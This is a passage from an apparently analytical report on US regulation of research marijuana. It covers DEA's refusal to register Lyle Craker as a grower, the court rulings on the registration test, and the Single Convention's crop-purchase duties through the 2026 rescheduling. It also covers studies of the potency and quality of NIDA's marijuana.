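She also relied on the Narcotics Manufacturing Act of 1960, which the 1970 Act replaced. The 1960 law required the government to limit the makers of each class of narcotic to "the smallest number of establishments" that would produce an adequate and uninterrupted supply. In 1970 Congress kept the idea of limiting the number of makers, but dropped the word "smallest" and added the phrase about competition. Leonhart concluded that Congress had raised the limit without removing it. An additional maker could now qualify by showing that either supply or competition was inadequate.

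The 1969 Senate hearings gave her some support. Senator Roman Hruska said that the United States had agreed with other countries to keep the number of narcotics producers low. Attorney General John Mitchell replied that the Justice Department had no intention of expanding the number "beyond necessity", and that the new wording was meant to protect consumers on price. In a written statement, the department said it should be able to license more makers if this would make prices more reasonable without significantly weakening drug control.

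The same history can support Craker. Congress loosened the earlier rule when it removed "smallest" from a provision it was otherwise copying, and the Justice Department, in its statement, treated effective drug control as the main objective. Leonhart conceded in a footnote that the 1970 text does not unambiguously set an absolute ceiling. She read it as requiring DEA to consider a limit along with the other five factors.

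### DEA's earlier position

Five years before it refused Craker, DEA had defended the opposite reading in court, in a dispute over raw materials for opioid painkillers. Johnson Matthey made oxycodone and hydrocodone in bulk and sold them to prescription drug manufacturers. It had to buy its raw material from Noramco and Mallinckrodt, then the only two companies registered to import opium and concentrated poppy straw. In 1998, Johnson Matthey applied to import its own. Both importers objected, but DEA registered Johnson Matthey in 2002 on the condition that it complete its facilities and pass a security inspection.

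Noramco took DEA to court, arguing that DEA had to consider whether the country needed another importer even if that importer could prevent diversion. A former DEA Administrator, Peter Bensinger, had testified at a hearing that not every qualified applicant was entitled to registration. DEA replied that it did not have to consider competition once it found that another importer would make diversion no harder to control. DEA later made an argument similar to Noramco's against Craker.

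The federal appeals court in Washington sided with DEA. In *Noramco of Delaware, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2004), Judge Henderson wrote that the first factor is meant to control diversion and that Congress directed DEA to limit competition only as a means to that end. Noramco objected that this reading made the statute's language about limits pointless. Henderson disagreed, because DEA would still have to limit the number of importers and manufacturers when controlling diversion required it.

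DEA had not been consistent before this, either. Leonhart's order reviewed a series of earlier decisions, all on applications to import drugs:

| DEA decision | Applicant | Drug or material | Did DEA weigh competition under the first factor? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Roxane | Cocaine hydrochloride | Yes, and found it inadequate | Registered |
| 2002 | Johnson Matthey | Opium and poppy straw concentrate | No | Registered, with conditions |
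| 2003 | Penick | Narcotic raw materials | Yes, and found it inadequate | Registered |
| 2006 | Chattem | Narcotic raw materials | No | Registered |
| 2009 | Craker | Marijuana | Yes, and found it adequate | Refused |

All four companies got their registrations, so the choice of reading had not kept any of them out. It did count against Craker.

The dates make it harder to explain the change as a gradual rethinking. DEA served Craker its order to show cause less than five months after the *Noramco* ruling, and the order stated that DEA "must limit" the number of growers. DEA lawyers argued for a cap at his hearing in 2005. In February 2006, while the case was still before Bittner, Leonhart registered Chattem without considering competition, citing *Noramco*.

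Leonhart also wrote in the Chattem decision that nothing in the Act's legislative history supported "any intention to limit the number of importers". She was addressing a separate requirement on import quantities, but the first factor applies the same limiting words to importers and bulk manufacturers, and three years later she cited legislative history to show that Congress wanted limits on both.

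Penick, which had become an importer only in 2004 after defeating Noramco's objections, challenged Chattem's registration in court. Judge Henderson (2007), in *Penick Corporation, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, again ruled for DEA. She noted evidence that nobody had documented diversion of narcotic raw materials imported into the United States and that there was no significant diversion at the bulk manufacturing level. DEA had also relied on its quotas and inspections to control any added risk. The lack of significant diversion is some evidence against the view that each new maker adds materially to the problem, though it comes from an industry with only a few registered companies, all closely supervised.

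Existing companies had commercial reasons to argue for a cap. In 1995 DEA ended their right to a hearing on applications from would-be manufacturers, to discourage abuse of the process. They can still file objections, and those opposed to a new importer can still demand a hearing.

### The 2013 ruling

Craker asked the federal appeals court in Boston to review the denial. The court waited while Leonhart considered his motion for reconsideration. She rejected it in August 2011, and the court decided the case in April 2013.

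The court reviewed the denial under a rule from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. Under that rule, a court first asked whether Congress had clearly answered the question at issue. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it, even if the judges would have read it differently.

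Craker and the government each argued that the first factor clearly supported their side. Judge Howard rejected both arguments, noting that DEA had taken inconsistent positions. At the second step he found DEA's reading reasonable. *Noramco* did not help Craker, because the Washington court had held only that the other reading was permissible. An agency may change its mind if it explains why, and Leonhart's long discussion of the clause met that requirement, which Howard, quoting an earlier case, called "not a difficult standard to meet".

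Craker also argued that DEA had shown no real risk of diversion. Howard answered that Leonhart had cited legislative history in which Congress recognized that each new manufacturer adds to the risk. Howard did not ask whether that assumption was true of marijuana growers under DEA supervision.

Finally, Craker argued that he should win even if DEA could consider supply and competition, because one grower could not amount to "adequately competitive conditions". Howard replied that this was not an antitrust case and that DEA could reasonably judge competition by price. Researchers received NIDA's marijuana free or at cost, Craker had not shown that he could charge less, and he was free to bid for the contract. The arrangement was not inadequate just because it might have been more competitive.

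Craker did not dispute that NIDA had more than 1,000 kilograms of marijuana, or that this was over ninety times what he would grow. He argued that DEA should measure supply against the projects the FDA had approved, rather than those NIDA had approved. Howard rejected this argument and added that Craker had not shown a shortage even by that measure, since NIDA's refusals reflected its judgment of the projects, not the size of its supply.

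The court denied the petition on the first factor and did not decide whether the treaty also barred Craker's registration. MAPS said in *U.S. First Circuit Court Upholds NIDA Monopoly on Marijuana for Research* that the ruling ended a 12-year effort and left the debate over medical marijuana to politics instead of research.

### The clause without deference

In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now interpret statutes themselves and may not accept an agency's reading simply because the text is ambiguous. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency's view can still inform a court, especially if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the law and has kept it since. He also wrote that abandoning *Chevron* did not by itself call earlier decisions into question.

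The rulings for DEA in *Noramco* and in Craker's case therefore still stand, although the courts accepted opposite readings of the same clause. Neither court decided which reading was better, because *Chevron* did not require it to, but a court hearing a new case would have to.

DEA could not rely on a consistent history, and its earliest positions also lean toward Craker. A regulation from shortly after 1970 provides that DEA need not limit the number of makers to fewer than effective controls against diversion allow "solely because a smaller number" could produce an adequate supply. The natural meaning is that diversion control determines the limit. Leonhart called the wording awkward and argued that it applies only when competition is inadequate. In 1974 DEA proposed rules that would have excluded evidence on supply and competition from hearings once a judge had found no threat to diversion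 controls. DEA withdrew the proposal after existing makers objected.

Even so, the statute's text better supports DEA's view that it must consider supply and competition. Congress specified a method for controlling diversion in Schedules I and II but not in the other schedules. It dealt with the applicant's own security separately, in the fifth factor. Henderson's reading in *Noramco* gives the limiting words effect only when DEA finds that another manufacturer would make diversion harder to control. Congress seems unlikely to have described the right number of establishments in such detail if DEA could usually ignore the description.

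Congress told DEA to consider the six factors, and Henderson held in *Penick* that they are components of the public interest rather than separate requirements, so an applicant can fail on one and still qualify. The clause therefore need not cap the number of makers until an applicant proves the market needs more. A court reading the clause for itself could require DEA to weigh the number of makers and also find that Leonhart gave too much weight to a risk she had treated as self-evident.

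Whether one grower can satisfy "adequately competitive conditions" is a closer question. DEA's focus on price has support in the 1969 hearings, where Mitchell explained the competition language as protection for consumers. Researchers who get a drug free or at cost are hardly paying a monopolist's price. But there was no competitor's price to compare with NIDA's, and price does not measure whether researchers can get the drug or whether a developer can depend on the source. The 1960 law had already allowed a single maker if one was enough. If a single government contractor also satisfies the 1970 law, the words Congress added about competition made little difference to marijuana. Craker's reading seems stronger, but the margin is small because others could bid for the contract every five years.

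DEA would still have considerable room to refuse applicants. Under *Loper Bright*, agencies keep the discretion Congress has given them, and Congress asked DEA to judge the public interest using terms as loose as "adequate". Courts also accept DEA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and the amount of marijuana in the vault was never in dispute. Under its 2020 rule, DEA asks growers for evidence that researchers want their marijuana, which suggests that it still takes demand into account in deciding how many to register.

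Even if Craker had won on the first factor, he would still have had to meet the treaty condition. Leonhart had found that Craker's plan to supply researchers directly would violate the Single Convention's rules on government control of the crop.

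## Whether the drug treaty requires a government monopoly

The Single Convention requires a government to monopolize the buying of the marijuana crop and the wholesale trade in it. It does not require a monopoly on growing, and its articles on marijuana do not limit how many growers a country may license. DEA relied on the treaty in 2009 when it refused to register Craker as a second grower. In 2018, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the arrangement with the University of Mississippi violated the same articles.

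### Five duties borrowed from opium

The treaty took effect for the United States in 1967. Under Article 28, a country that permits the growing of cannabis must apply the controls that Article 23 sets out for the opium poppy. The alternative is to ban cultivation. Article 23 gives a government agency five duties:

- designate the areas and plots where people may grow the plant;
- license the growers, and allow nobody else to grow;
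- state on each license how much land it covers;
- buy each grower's whole crop and take physical possession of it as soon as possible, and no later than four months after the harvest ends;
- hold the exclusive right to import, export, trade wholesale and keep stocks.

A single agency must perform all five functions "if the constitution of the Party concerned permits it". The agency's exclusive right need not cover "medicinal" cannabis or cannabis preparations, but the agency must still buy the raw crop that goes into them.

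According to the UN's official commentary of 1973, the drafters had two reasons for making governments buy the crop. In the past, licensed private traders had bought harvests and large quantities had leaked into the illicit market. Prompt payment at a good price would also give farmers a reason to hand over everything they had grown.

Congress brought these duties into domestic law through the treaty condition in Section 303 (21 U.S.C. 823(a)), which covers treaties in effect on May 1, 1971. The applicant's burden of proof is awkward here because much of the condition concerns what the government does. A grower can improve its security, for example, but cannot make DEA buy its crop. If the government neglects its Article 23 duties, DEA cannot lawfully register any grower, however reliable.

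### The 2018 opinion

In August 2016 DEA announced that it would register more growers to supply researchers. The growers would work independently of NIDA and ship marijuana only with DEA's written approval. DEA reasoned that this would prevent private trade outside federal supervision, one of the things the treaty was meant to stop.

Henry Whitaker of the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives federal agencies authoritative legal advice, rejected that reasoning in the Department of Justice's *Licensing Marijuana Cultivation in Compliance with the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2018). The department did not publish the opinion until 2020. Whitaker accepted that DEA already performed the three duties concerning land and licenses, through its registrations and quotas. He found that the Mississippi arrangement fell short in three other respects:

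- Two agencies shared the work. DEA registered the university, while NIDA supervised the crop under its contract. Nothing in the Constitution prevents one agency from doing both. Nor could NIDA count as DEA's agent, because no statute allows DEA to direct it.
- Neither agency took physical possession. The university stored the marijuana on its own premises and shipped it to researchers. Whitaker thought NIDA had at most constructive possession, meaning legal power over something that another person holds. Under the contract, the university worked "not as an agent of the Government".
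- No agency held the wholesale monopoly. In Whitaker's view, regulating the university's shipments was not enough, because the agency itself had to own the marijuana and be its only distributor.

DEA already knew that the work was divided. In 2011, when Leonhart declined to reconsider Craker's case, she conceded that the United States "fails to adhere strictly" to the single-agency rule, which she attributed to existing statutes, regulations and appropriations. A member of Congress had complained about the same breach in 1983. DEA still kept registering the university while citing the treaty against Craker.

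The best evidence for Whitaker's reading is how precise Article 23 is. The drafters left some matters to each government's judgment. Article 28, for instance, asks only for such measures "as may be necessary" to prevent misuse of cannabis leaves. But for the crop, they specified a purchase, physical possession and a four-month deadline. It is hard to believe that they also meant to let governments substitute any other method they thought would work equally well.

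Whitaker found further support in an earlier draft of the treaty. It would have allowed a "licensed scientific institute" to produce small amounts of cannabis for research under close state supervision, an arrangement similar to the Mississippi program. The drafters dropped this provision and applied the opium rules instead. The provision also dealt with exports to other governments, so the comparison is imperfect, but its removal suggests that the drafters considered supervised private growing for research and decided against it.

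### Replies to the opinion

State Department lawyers, whom Whitaker consulted, raised some of the most substantial objections. They cited Article 39, which lets a country adopt stricter controls than the treaty requires. They argued that NIDA's contract guarded against diversion while the plants were growing, whereas Article 23 deals mainly with the crop after harvest. Whitaker answered that a substitute must be clearly stricter, as when a country bans a drug instead of licensing it, and that good security on the farm did not make up for leaving storage and distribution outside the government.

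Whitaker's argument about the treaty's wording is stronger than the State Department's, but the department's argument about the treaty's purpose is stronger than he allowed. The drafters feared private traders who bought crops and sold them on. The Mississippi program had no such traders, and NIDA controlled every delivery.

The State Department also cited Australia, Canada, Israel and the United Kingdom as countries where private growers distribute marijuana and the government never takes possession of it. Whitaker gave little weight to four countries out of the treaty's 186 parties. He cited the Czech Republic, where growers must sell to a state institute that buys within four months, and Italy, where the army appeared to be the only authorized grower. He also noted that India, Turkey and Peru take possession of opium or coca crops under the same system of controls. This evidence is mixed,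 and Whitaker called it inconclusive for marijuana.

American practice is a greater difficulty for Whitaker. Courts give weight to how the executive branch has consistently applied a treaty, and it had registered the university for decades without buying the crop. He replied that practice cannot change clear text, so the dispute depends on whether "take physical possession" is clear. It probably is, because growers must also "deliver their total crops" to the agency, and a grower who keeps the crop in its own vault has not delivered it.

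The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors compliance with the treaty, had never objected to the American arrangement. This is weak evidence that the arrangement complies, because the Board's job is to identify breaches that seriously endanger the treaty's aims. In its 2014 report, the Board listed the same duties as Whitaker and added that many national programs did not meet them.

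In 2007, Judge Bittner had relied instead on the treaty's exceptions for "medicinal" material and "special stocks". Leonhart answered in 2009 that "medicinal cannabis" did not exist in the United States, because federal law recognized no medical use for marijuana. Even if Leonhart was wrong, the medicinal exception would not have covered everything Craker wanted to do. It removes the government's exclusive right to trade but not its duty to buy the crop, so DEA would still have had to buy his harvest before he could supply anyone.

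Whitaker's reading did not rule out additional growers. He told DEA that it could take title to the plants before they were grown, supervise growers closely enough to make them its agents, or station an employee at the university after the harvest. He thought DEA could do all this without new legislation and pay for it from registrants' fees.

### The 2020 rule

DEA had received about 38 applications since its 2016 announcement, and it now had to write a rule before it could approve any of them. Some commenters wanted a health agency or a private contractor to run the program. DEA replied in the Federal Register that it had no choice, because the law required one government agency to perform all five duties and Congress had already given DEA the three concerning land and licenses.

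DEA described how it expected a purchase to work:

1. The grower and the researcher agree on a price and pay DEA an administrative fee.
2. After the harvest, the grower tells DEA that the marijuana is ready.
3. Two DEA agents drive to the site and buy the crop. In most cases they resell it to the researcher there on the same day.
4. Any marijuana without an immediate buyer goes into secure storage at the grower's site. The grower later ships it on DEA's behalf.

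Researchers who grow for their own use also have to sell their crop to DEA and buy it back. Since they are in effect negotiating with themselves, DEA lets them set a nominal price, so the fee is the only real cost. DEA calculated a fee of $326 a kilogram by dividing its estimated annual cost, $651,318, by the 2,000 kilograms the university was allowed to grow for NIDA in 2019.

The cost estimate also shows that DEA expected to hold the crops only briefly. Three staff members accounted for $592,269 of the estimate, while visits to collect the crops would cost only $19,683 a year with three growers, or $98,415 with fifteen. DEA accepted no liability for the quality of the marijuana, reasoning that it would rarely hold a crop for long.

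This arrangement corrects two of the faults Whitaker found, since one agency is now in charge and owns the marijuana. It is less clear whether the government takes possession. When agents hand a crop to a researcher on the day they buy it, the government has physically taken it, though briefly. When the crop goes back into the grower's vault and the grower ships it later, the arrangement looks much like the one in Mississippi, except that ownership has changed.

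DEA also read the treaty flexibly where a strict reading would have been unworkable. Growers must deliver their "total crops", but DEA does not count the small samples they send for testing. It reasoned that the drafters expected growers to sell their marijuana, and that nobody would buy it untested. That reasoning is sensible, but it relies on the treaty's purpose, and Whitaker had refused to accept that kind of argument in defense of the 2016 policy.

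### The 2022 ruling

Craker and the Scottsdale Research Institute challenged the rule in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. DEA had approved Scottsdale's application in the fall of 2021, but Craker, who had reapplied under the 2016 policy, was still waiting. In *Scottsdale Research Institute v. DEA* (2022), Judge Kayatta rejected all of their arguments.

The petitioners' main argument about the treaty concerned its exception for medicinal cannabis. DEA had limited that term to products that companies can legally market under federal food and drug law. The petitioners argued that the treaty defines medicinal opium as any opium that has undergone the processes needed to adapt it for medicinal use, and that medicinal cannabis, by analogy, would not need federal marketing approval.

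Kayatta acknowledged that the treaty offered support for this broader meaning. He upheld DEA's definition anyway, because the treaty allows governments to give up control over medicinal cannabis but does not require it. Congress had given DEA broad power to make rules about controlled drugs, and DEA could use it to keep exclusive control of marijuana until the Food and Drug Administration approved a medicine.

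The petitioners also cited *Grinspoon v. DEA* (1987), in which the same court had stopped DEA from treating "accepted medical use" as if it meant approval by the Food and Drug Administration. Kayatta said *Grinspoon* was different because Congress wrote the phrase at issue there, whereas "medicinal cannabis" was a term in DEA's own rule.

Several other arguments failed:

- The petitioners said DEA should have published Whitaker's opinion with its proposal. Kayatta found that DEA had explained its reasoning adequately, and that the petitioners could not say what they would have added had they seen the opinion sooner.
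- They objected to DEA's statement that it may not register an unlimited number of manufacturers. Kayatta found the statement consistent with the Act and noted that the rule set no specific cap.
- They asked why researchers could buy from the university, whose past growing had breached the treaty on the government's own reading, but not from state-licensed dispensaries. Kayatta answered that the university had a federal registration and the dispensaries did not.
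- Craker said it was unfair to apply the new rule to an application he had already filed. Kayatta replied that filing an application does not freeze the law in the applicant's favor.

The decision supports Whitaker less than its result suggests. Kayatta listed the purchase of the crop among the treaty's requirements, but he did not have to examine the State Department's objections. DEA had told commenters that it was bound by the law as it and the Justice Department understood it, but the court's ruling on the medicinal exception was that DEA could keep control of medicinal cannabis whether or not the treaty required it to.

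### The 2024 opinion

The treaty came up again when the Biden administration considered moving marijuana to Schedule III. The Office of Legal Counsel had advised in 1972 that the treaty required marijuana to stay in Schedule I or II, mainly because Congress had provided production and import quotas only for those schedules. A federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 1977.

Christopher Fonzone, who headed the office in 2024, reached a different conclusion in the Department of Justice's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024), though he called the question close. He reasoned that the treaty's drafters expected countries to carry it out through regulations as well as laws, so a drug's schedule did not have to supply every control. Congress had also changed the Act since the earlier advice. In 1978 it let the Attorney General require treaty reports on drugs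 in any schedule, and in 1984 it authorized import and export permits for drugs like marijuana in Schedule III. Production quotas remained a "modest gap", which Fonzone thought DEA could close by regulation.

Fonzone's treaty analysis did not discuss the duty to buy the crop, the most demanding of the five duties. The Schedule III registration test also lacks the treaty condition that Whitaker had relied on. Fonzone addressed that omission in a footnote, writing that DEA must consider the public interest when it registers a Schedule III manufacturer and that complying with treaties is "plainly in the public interest".

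In Craker's case, Leonhart had treated a similar omission as deliberate, when the words about limiting manufacturers were left out. By the same logic, Congress meant the treaty condition to apply only to Schedules I and II. Fonzone's answer is reasonable, since DEA has wide discretion over the public interest, but it makes the treaty a matter of DEA's judgment in Schedule III rather than an express condition.

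### Buying a crop and selling it back

The Justice Department relied on Fonzone's opinion in April 2026, when it moved state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III. The department kept the government's duty to buy the crop but reduced it to what the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026) calls a "nominal price purchase-and-resale mechanism". According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, every registered manufacturer must set a nominal price for its crop, and DEA buys the crop at that price and sells it back for the same amount plus an administrative fee. Until then, the manufacturer must keep the crop in a facility that DEA can enter.

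| Duty under Article 23 | University of Mississippi before 2018 | Research growers, 2020 rule | State-licensed growers, 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designate land, license growers, fix the area | DEA | DEA | DEA, using state credentials |
| Buy the crop | Neither agency bought it | DEA, at a price the grower and researcher agree | DEA, at a nominal price |
| Take physical possession | University stored it | DEA agents collect it, or it stays in the grower's secure store | Grower stores it where DEA has access |
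| Control wholesale trade | NIDA approved deliveries, university shipped | DEA sells to researchers | DEA resells the crop |

This arrangement satisfies the word "purchase" but does little of what the drafters intended. They expected a good price to persuade farmers to deliver everything. A nominal price gives the grower no reason to declare the whole crop, because the grower's real income comes from later sales to customers. The sale also puts the government between the grower and private buyers only briefly, since the grower gets the same marijuana back and can sell it to other registrants.

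It may not satisfy the words "physical possession" either. Whitaker had written that government agents must have direct physical access to the crop, "not simply the ability or power to obtain access". DEA's right to enter a facility gives it only that ability unless its agents go there.

Sending agents would be a large undertaking. In 2020 DEA estimated that each collection would cost $2,187 and take two agents a full working day, and that each grower would have three harvests a year. At those rates, collecting from 1,000 growers would cost about $6.6 million and take 6,000 agent-days a year. DEA planned the research program around fifteen growers at most. The nearly 7,000 state-licensed applicants include dispensaries, but there could still be far more than fifteen growers among them.

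DEA could still use the sale as an inspection. A grower may not move the crop until the transaction is complete, so DEA can weigh it and compare it with the grower's quota. But DEA could do the same under its ordinary powers to inspect sites and require records. For research growers, the 2016 policy already combined those powers with written approval for every shipment. Buying the crop also gives DEA legal title, but DEA gives that up almost at once, so most of the control comes from rules that would apply without the purchase.

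The medicinal exception offers a better defense of the buy-back arrangement. The move to Schedule III undercuts Leonhart's reason for saying that medicinal cannabis did not exist. If state-licensed marijuana falls within the exception, the government no longer needs a monopoly on wholesale trade and only has to buy the raw crop first. Whitaker had noted that makers of medicinal marijuana would have to buy their stocks from the government agency, and a grower that buys back its own harvest formally meets that requirement. It is still a problem that DEA may never take physical possession of the crop.

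### A treaty inside a licensing test

The United States departed from Article 23 for decades without an objection from the International Narcotics Control Board. The breach mattered in practice because Congress had made treaty compliance a condition of registration. In 2016, DEA announced a policy to register more growers, but it could not carry out the policy once Whitaker concluded that it did not meet this condition, although neither the statute nor the treaty had changed. DEA approved none of the applications made under the 2016 policy until it had written a new rule.

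Officials have also applied the treaty where Congress did not tell them to. The Act lets DEA waive registration for some manufacturers if this is consistent with public health and safety, and the waiver provision does not mention treaties. DEA refused to waive registration for research growers, partly because of the Single Convention, and the First Circuit accepted this as a proper use of its discretion. The Justice Department also added the treaty to its rules for Schedule III. Houck (2026) explains in *FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and Those Subject to State-Issued Licenses Rescheduled* that DEA must register state licensees unless this would be inconsistent with the public interest or the Single Convention. Congress had left the treaty condition out of the Schedule III test.

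How strictly the condition applies depends on who interprets it. For decades officials excused the university from it, but in 2009 DEA enforced it against Craker. The government can conveniently refuse newcomers by citing a condition that it is itself breaching, because no applicant can fix the breach. The interpretation can also loosen. In 2020 DEA said that letting researchers obtain marijuana from unregistered state sources would be inconsistent with the treaty, but under the 2026 order, researchers incur no federal drug liability merely for obtaining it from a state licensee.

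Some commenters on the 2020 rule wanted the United States to seek an amendment to the treaty, or to withdraw and rejoin with a reservation on cannabis. DEA replied that both were beyond its authority. Even a successful renegotiation might not change what domestic law requires, because Congress tied the registration test to treaties in effect on May 1, 1971. A court would have to decide whether obligations the country had since given up still counted. Congress could avoid that question by amending the test.

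## Whether licensed marijuana met researchers' needs

The exception for marijuana research is useful only if scientists can get marijuana that suits their studies. The Mississippi crop seems to have been good enough for much of the research NIDA funded. It was far less useful to people who wanted to turn the plant into a prescription medicine, partly because federal health officials did not think the program was for that.

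### The extra review from 1999 to 2015

Between December 1999 and June 2015, scientists who wanted to study marijuana without NIH money needed a Public Health Service committee to approve each protocol, under HHS's *Announcement of the Department of Health and Human Services' Guidance on Procedures* (1999). They also needed an FDA exemption for trials in people and a DEA registration, for which the health department already judged the merit of the research. Scientists studying heroin did not need the committee's approval, and according to POZ's *Medical Marijuana Research in the U.S. Just Got Easier* (2015), the government required it for no other drug.

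NIDA's crop was limited, and the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, had just reported that smoking marijuana exposed patients to many harmful substances. HHS therefore favored trials in serious illness, uses with no other treatment, and work on ways to take the drug without smoking it. If supplies ran short, NIH-funded studies would come first, other government studies next and private studies last. Requests for a single patient were unlikely to succeed.

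The guidance, quoting the Institute of Medicine, also said that the purpose of trials of smoked marijuana "would not be to develop marijuana as a licensed drug". MAPS, the nonprofit behind Craker's application, wanted to do almost exactly that, so its project conflicted with the program's purpose before any committee had read a protocol.

The review did give privately funded scientists a regular way to obtain the licensed marijuana. On an undated web page from the period, HHS reported that seven proposals the committee had approved were due to begin that spring. Another five were waiting on DEA, so the committee was not the only source of delay.

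In June 2015 HHS abolished the committee because its work overlapped with the FDA's, according to *Announcement of Revision to the Department of Health and Human Services Guidance* (2015). Both checked that trials were well controlled and followed good clinical practice, and both preferred alternatives to smoking. In the earliest trials, though, the FDA looks mainly at safety, while the committee could also object to a weak design. HHS had promised in 1999 to decide within five years whether to keep the procedures, but it kept them for more than fifteen.

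### Refused and delayed projects

NIDA could block a study before the committee existed. Donald Abrams, an AIDS doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, wanted to test whether smoked marijuana helped patients with HIV-related wasting to gain weight. NIDA's director, Leshner (1995), refused in April of that year to supply it and gave three main reasons:

- Patients would take home two weeks' marijuana at a time, so nobody could tell how much they smoked or link the dose to any weight gain.
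- The study was too small. A similar federal study with 56 patients had been unable to settle its question.
- Abrams had not planned to measure what the patients ate.

A funding agency could fairly make these ordinary criticisms of a trial's design, but NIDA was also the only lawful source of marijuana. Americans for Safe Access, a group that campaigns for medical marijuana, lists an AIDS-wasting study among those that NIDA refused after the FDA had allowed them. If there had been another supplier, Abrams could have sought private money and run the study even though NIDA thought it was weak.

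The group's list also includes a migraine study, which seems to be the one Ethan Russo was planning in 1999. According to MAPS, NIDA told Russo that his protocol was the first it had received that asked to buy marijuana. He needed 200 marijuana cigarettes and 200 placebos. MAPS was already worried about the new review, but expected money to be the main obstacle if the study passed.

The third case is harder to defend. Chemic Labs, a DEA-registered analytical laboratory, asked for 10 grams of marijuana to test a vaporizer, a device that heats the plant without burning it. Americans for Safe Access reports that the laboratory waited more than two years before being refused. The committee may have found real faults in the proposal, but scarcity cannot have been the problem, since NIDA's stock in August 2005 was about 100,000 times what Chemic wanted. The project also fitted HHS's stated priority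 of finding alternatives to smoking.

Judge Bittner relied on refusals like these in 2007 when she found the supply inadequate. But they are few, and NIDA's defenders could point to the projects it did supply. According to a paper from the late 1990s in the Alaska Legislature's committee files, NIDA had provided marijuana to most of the groups that applied. Neither side's figures cover scientists who never applied because they expected a refusal.

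### How the marijuana compared with what people buy

By 2015 several states allowed people to buy marijuana in shops, so scientists could compare it with NIDA's. *Compromised External Validity* (Vergara, Bidwell and colleagues, 2017) compared 98 samples listed on NIDA's website with 2,980 that a commercial laboratory, Steep Hill, had tested in Denver, Oakland, Sacramento and Seattle in 2013 and 2014. It covered six cannabinoids, the family of chemicals that includes THC and the non-intoxicating CBD. The average strength for each cannabinoid excluded samples with less than 1 percent of it.

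Marijuana from the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) averaged 5.15 percent THC, which was 27 to 35 percent of the level in marijuana sold in four cities. Seattle's was the strongest, at 19.04 percent. NIDA's marijuana had the least CBD, at 6.16 percent, compared with 12.83 percent in Sacramento. It had 11 to 23 times as much cannabinol as the cities' marijuana. Cannabinol forms as THC breaks down in storage.

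The comparison has weaknesses, most of which Vergara and colleagues acknowledged. They had not chosen the market samples at random, and the two sets of results came from different laboratories using different methods, although they converted the results to a common basis. NIDA's samples mostly fell within the range found in Oakland and Sacramento but covered only part of it. Vergara and colleagues noted that NIDA's list might even compare well with the variety in a single shop.

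The strongest product available also matters more to a researcher than the average. *Scientists say the government's only pot farm has moldy samples* (Hellerman, 2017) reports that NIDA's strongest marijuana in 2017 had 13 percent THC, well below the average sample in Seattle. This may not matter for a study of how a fixed low dose of THC affects driving, but it matters a great deal for a study of what happens to people who use what the shops sell. NIDA's website also offered no edibles or concentrates in May 2016, when Colorado shops were selling about 650,000 edible units a month.

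The genetic evidence is more limited. Schwabe, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Genetic Structure of Cannabis sativa*, analyzed 49 samples: 35 high-THC varieties, three high-CBD varieties, nine hemp plants, and two samples from NIDA. They compared ten short stretches of DNA that growers are unlikely to have selected for, and used a statistical program to estimate how much of each sample's ancestry came from each of two groups. On average, hemp had 96 percent of its ancestry in one group, while the high-THC varieties had 75 percent in the other. The two NIDA samples had 97 percent in the hemp group.

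Schwabe and colleagues said they were not claiming that the government supplied hemp. Durban Poison, a popular high-THC variety, also fell in the hemp group. The DNA they studied does not determine potency, and they did not measure cannabinoids in any sample. Two samples are too few to describe NIDA's whole stock. Schwabe and colleagues got both through another study because NIDA had restricted access for non-medical research. Their result suggests that the Mississippi plants had a different ancestry from most retail varieties. Vergara's potency figures are better evidence that the licensed supply lacked something researchers needed.

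### The trial in veterans

The best-known complaint came from a trial of smoked marijuana for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). MAPS sponsored the trial, Colorado's health department funded it with a $2.156 million grant, and Sue Sisley, an Arizona doctor, ran it at the Scottsdale Research Institute. The Public Health Service committee approved the protocol in March 2014, according to RallyPoint's *White House to Let Researchers Study Medical Marijuana for PTSD*. Sisley's group did not enroll its first veterans until January 2017.

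When the marijuana arrived in 2016, Sisley told Hellerman, most of it looked like green talcum powder. A laboratory in Colorado measured 8 percent THC in a batch that NIDA had labeled 13 percent. Tests in Chicago found between 23,000 and 64,000 units of yeast and mold per gram. States that limit yeast and mold in marijuana sold in shops often set the maximum at 10,000 units per gram.

NIDA replied that its own tests showed 10 to 12 percent THC and that the Colorado laboratory had probably caused the mold by leaving samples in a refrigerator for two days. MAPS's head of clinical trials answered that samples that had never left the freezer also had high mold counts. Neither NIDA nor the university tested for mold before shipping. NIDA said that no researcher had raised the matter before.

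A week after Hellerman's article appeared, MAPS, the trial's sponsor, gave a milder account in its *Statement on the Adequacy of Marijuana Provided by NIDA* (2017). It reported that all six batches were free of harmful microbes, traces of lead were within safety guidelines, and only one batch differed significantly from its label. MAPS attributed that difference to uneven mixing and the difficulty of sampling a fine powder. MAPS had campaigned against the monopoly for years, and Scottsdale had applied to become a grower, so this concession from an interested party deserves weight. Johns Hopkins University had already left the trial. A MAPS spokesman told Leafly, a cannabis news site, that the main reason was publicity about the marijuana's quality.

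*The short-term impact of 3 smoked cannabis preparations versus placebo* (Bonn-Miller, Sisley and colleagues, 2021) reported the results of a trial that randomly assigned 80 veterans to one of four groups. Each veteran could smoke up to 1.8 grams a day for three weeks, and clinicians scored symptoms from 0 to 80 before and after. The average starting score was about 37.

| Group | THC | CBD | Average smoked in three weeks | Average fall in score |
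|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Under 0.03% | Under 0.01% | 8.4 g | 13.1 |
| High THC | About 12% (NIDA), 9% (independent laboratory) | Under 0.05% | 14.6 g | 15.2 |
| High CBD | 0.5% | 11% | 14.3 g | 8.4 |
| THC and CBD | 7.9% | 8.1% | 8.2 g | 8.5 |

All four groups improved, and the differences between them were not statistically significant (p = 0.15). After two weeks without marijuana, 74 veterans tried a second preparation. Those who smoked the THC and CBD mixture improved most, but the second stage had no placebo group.

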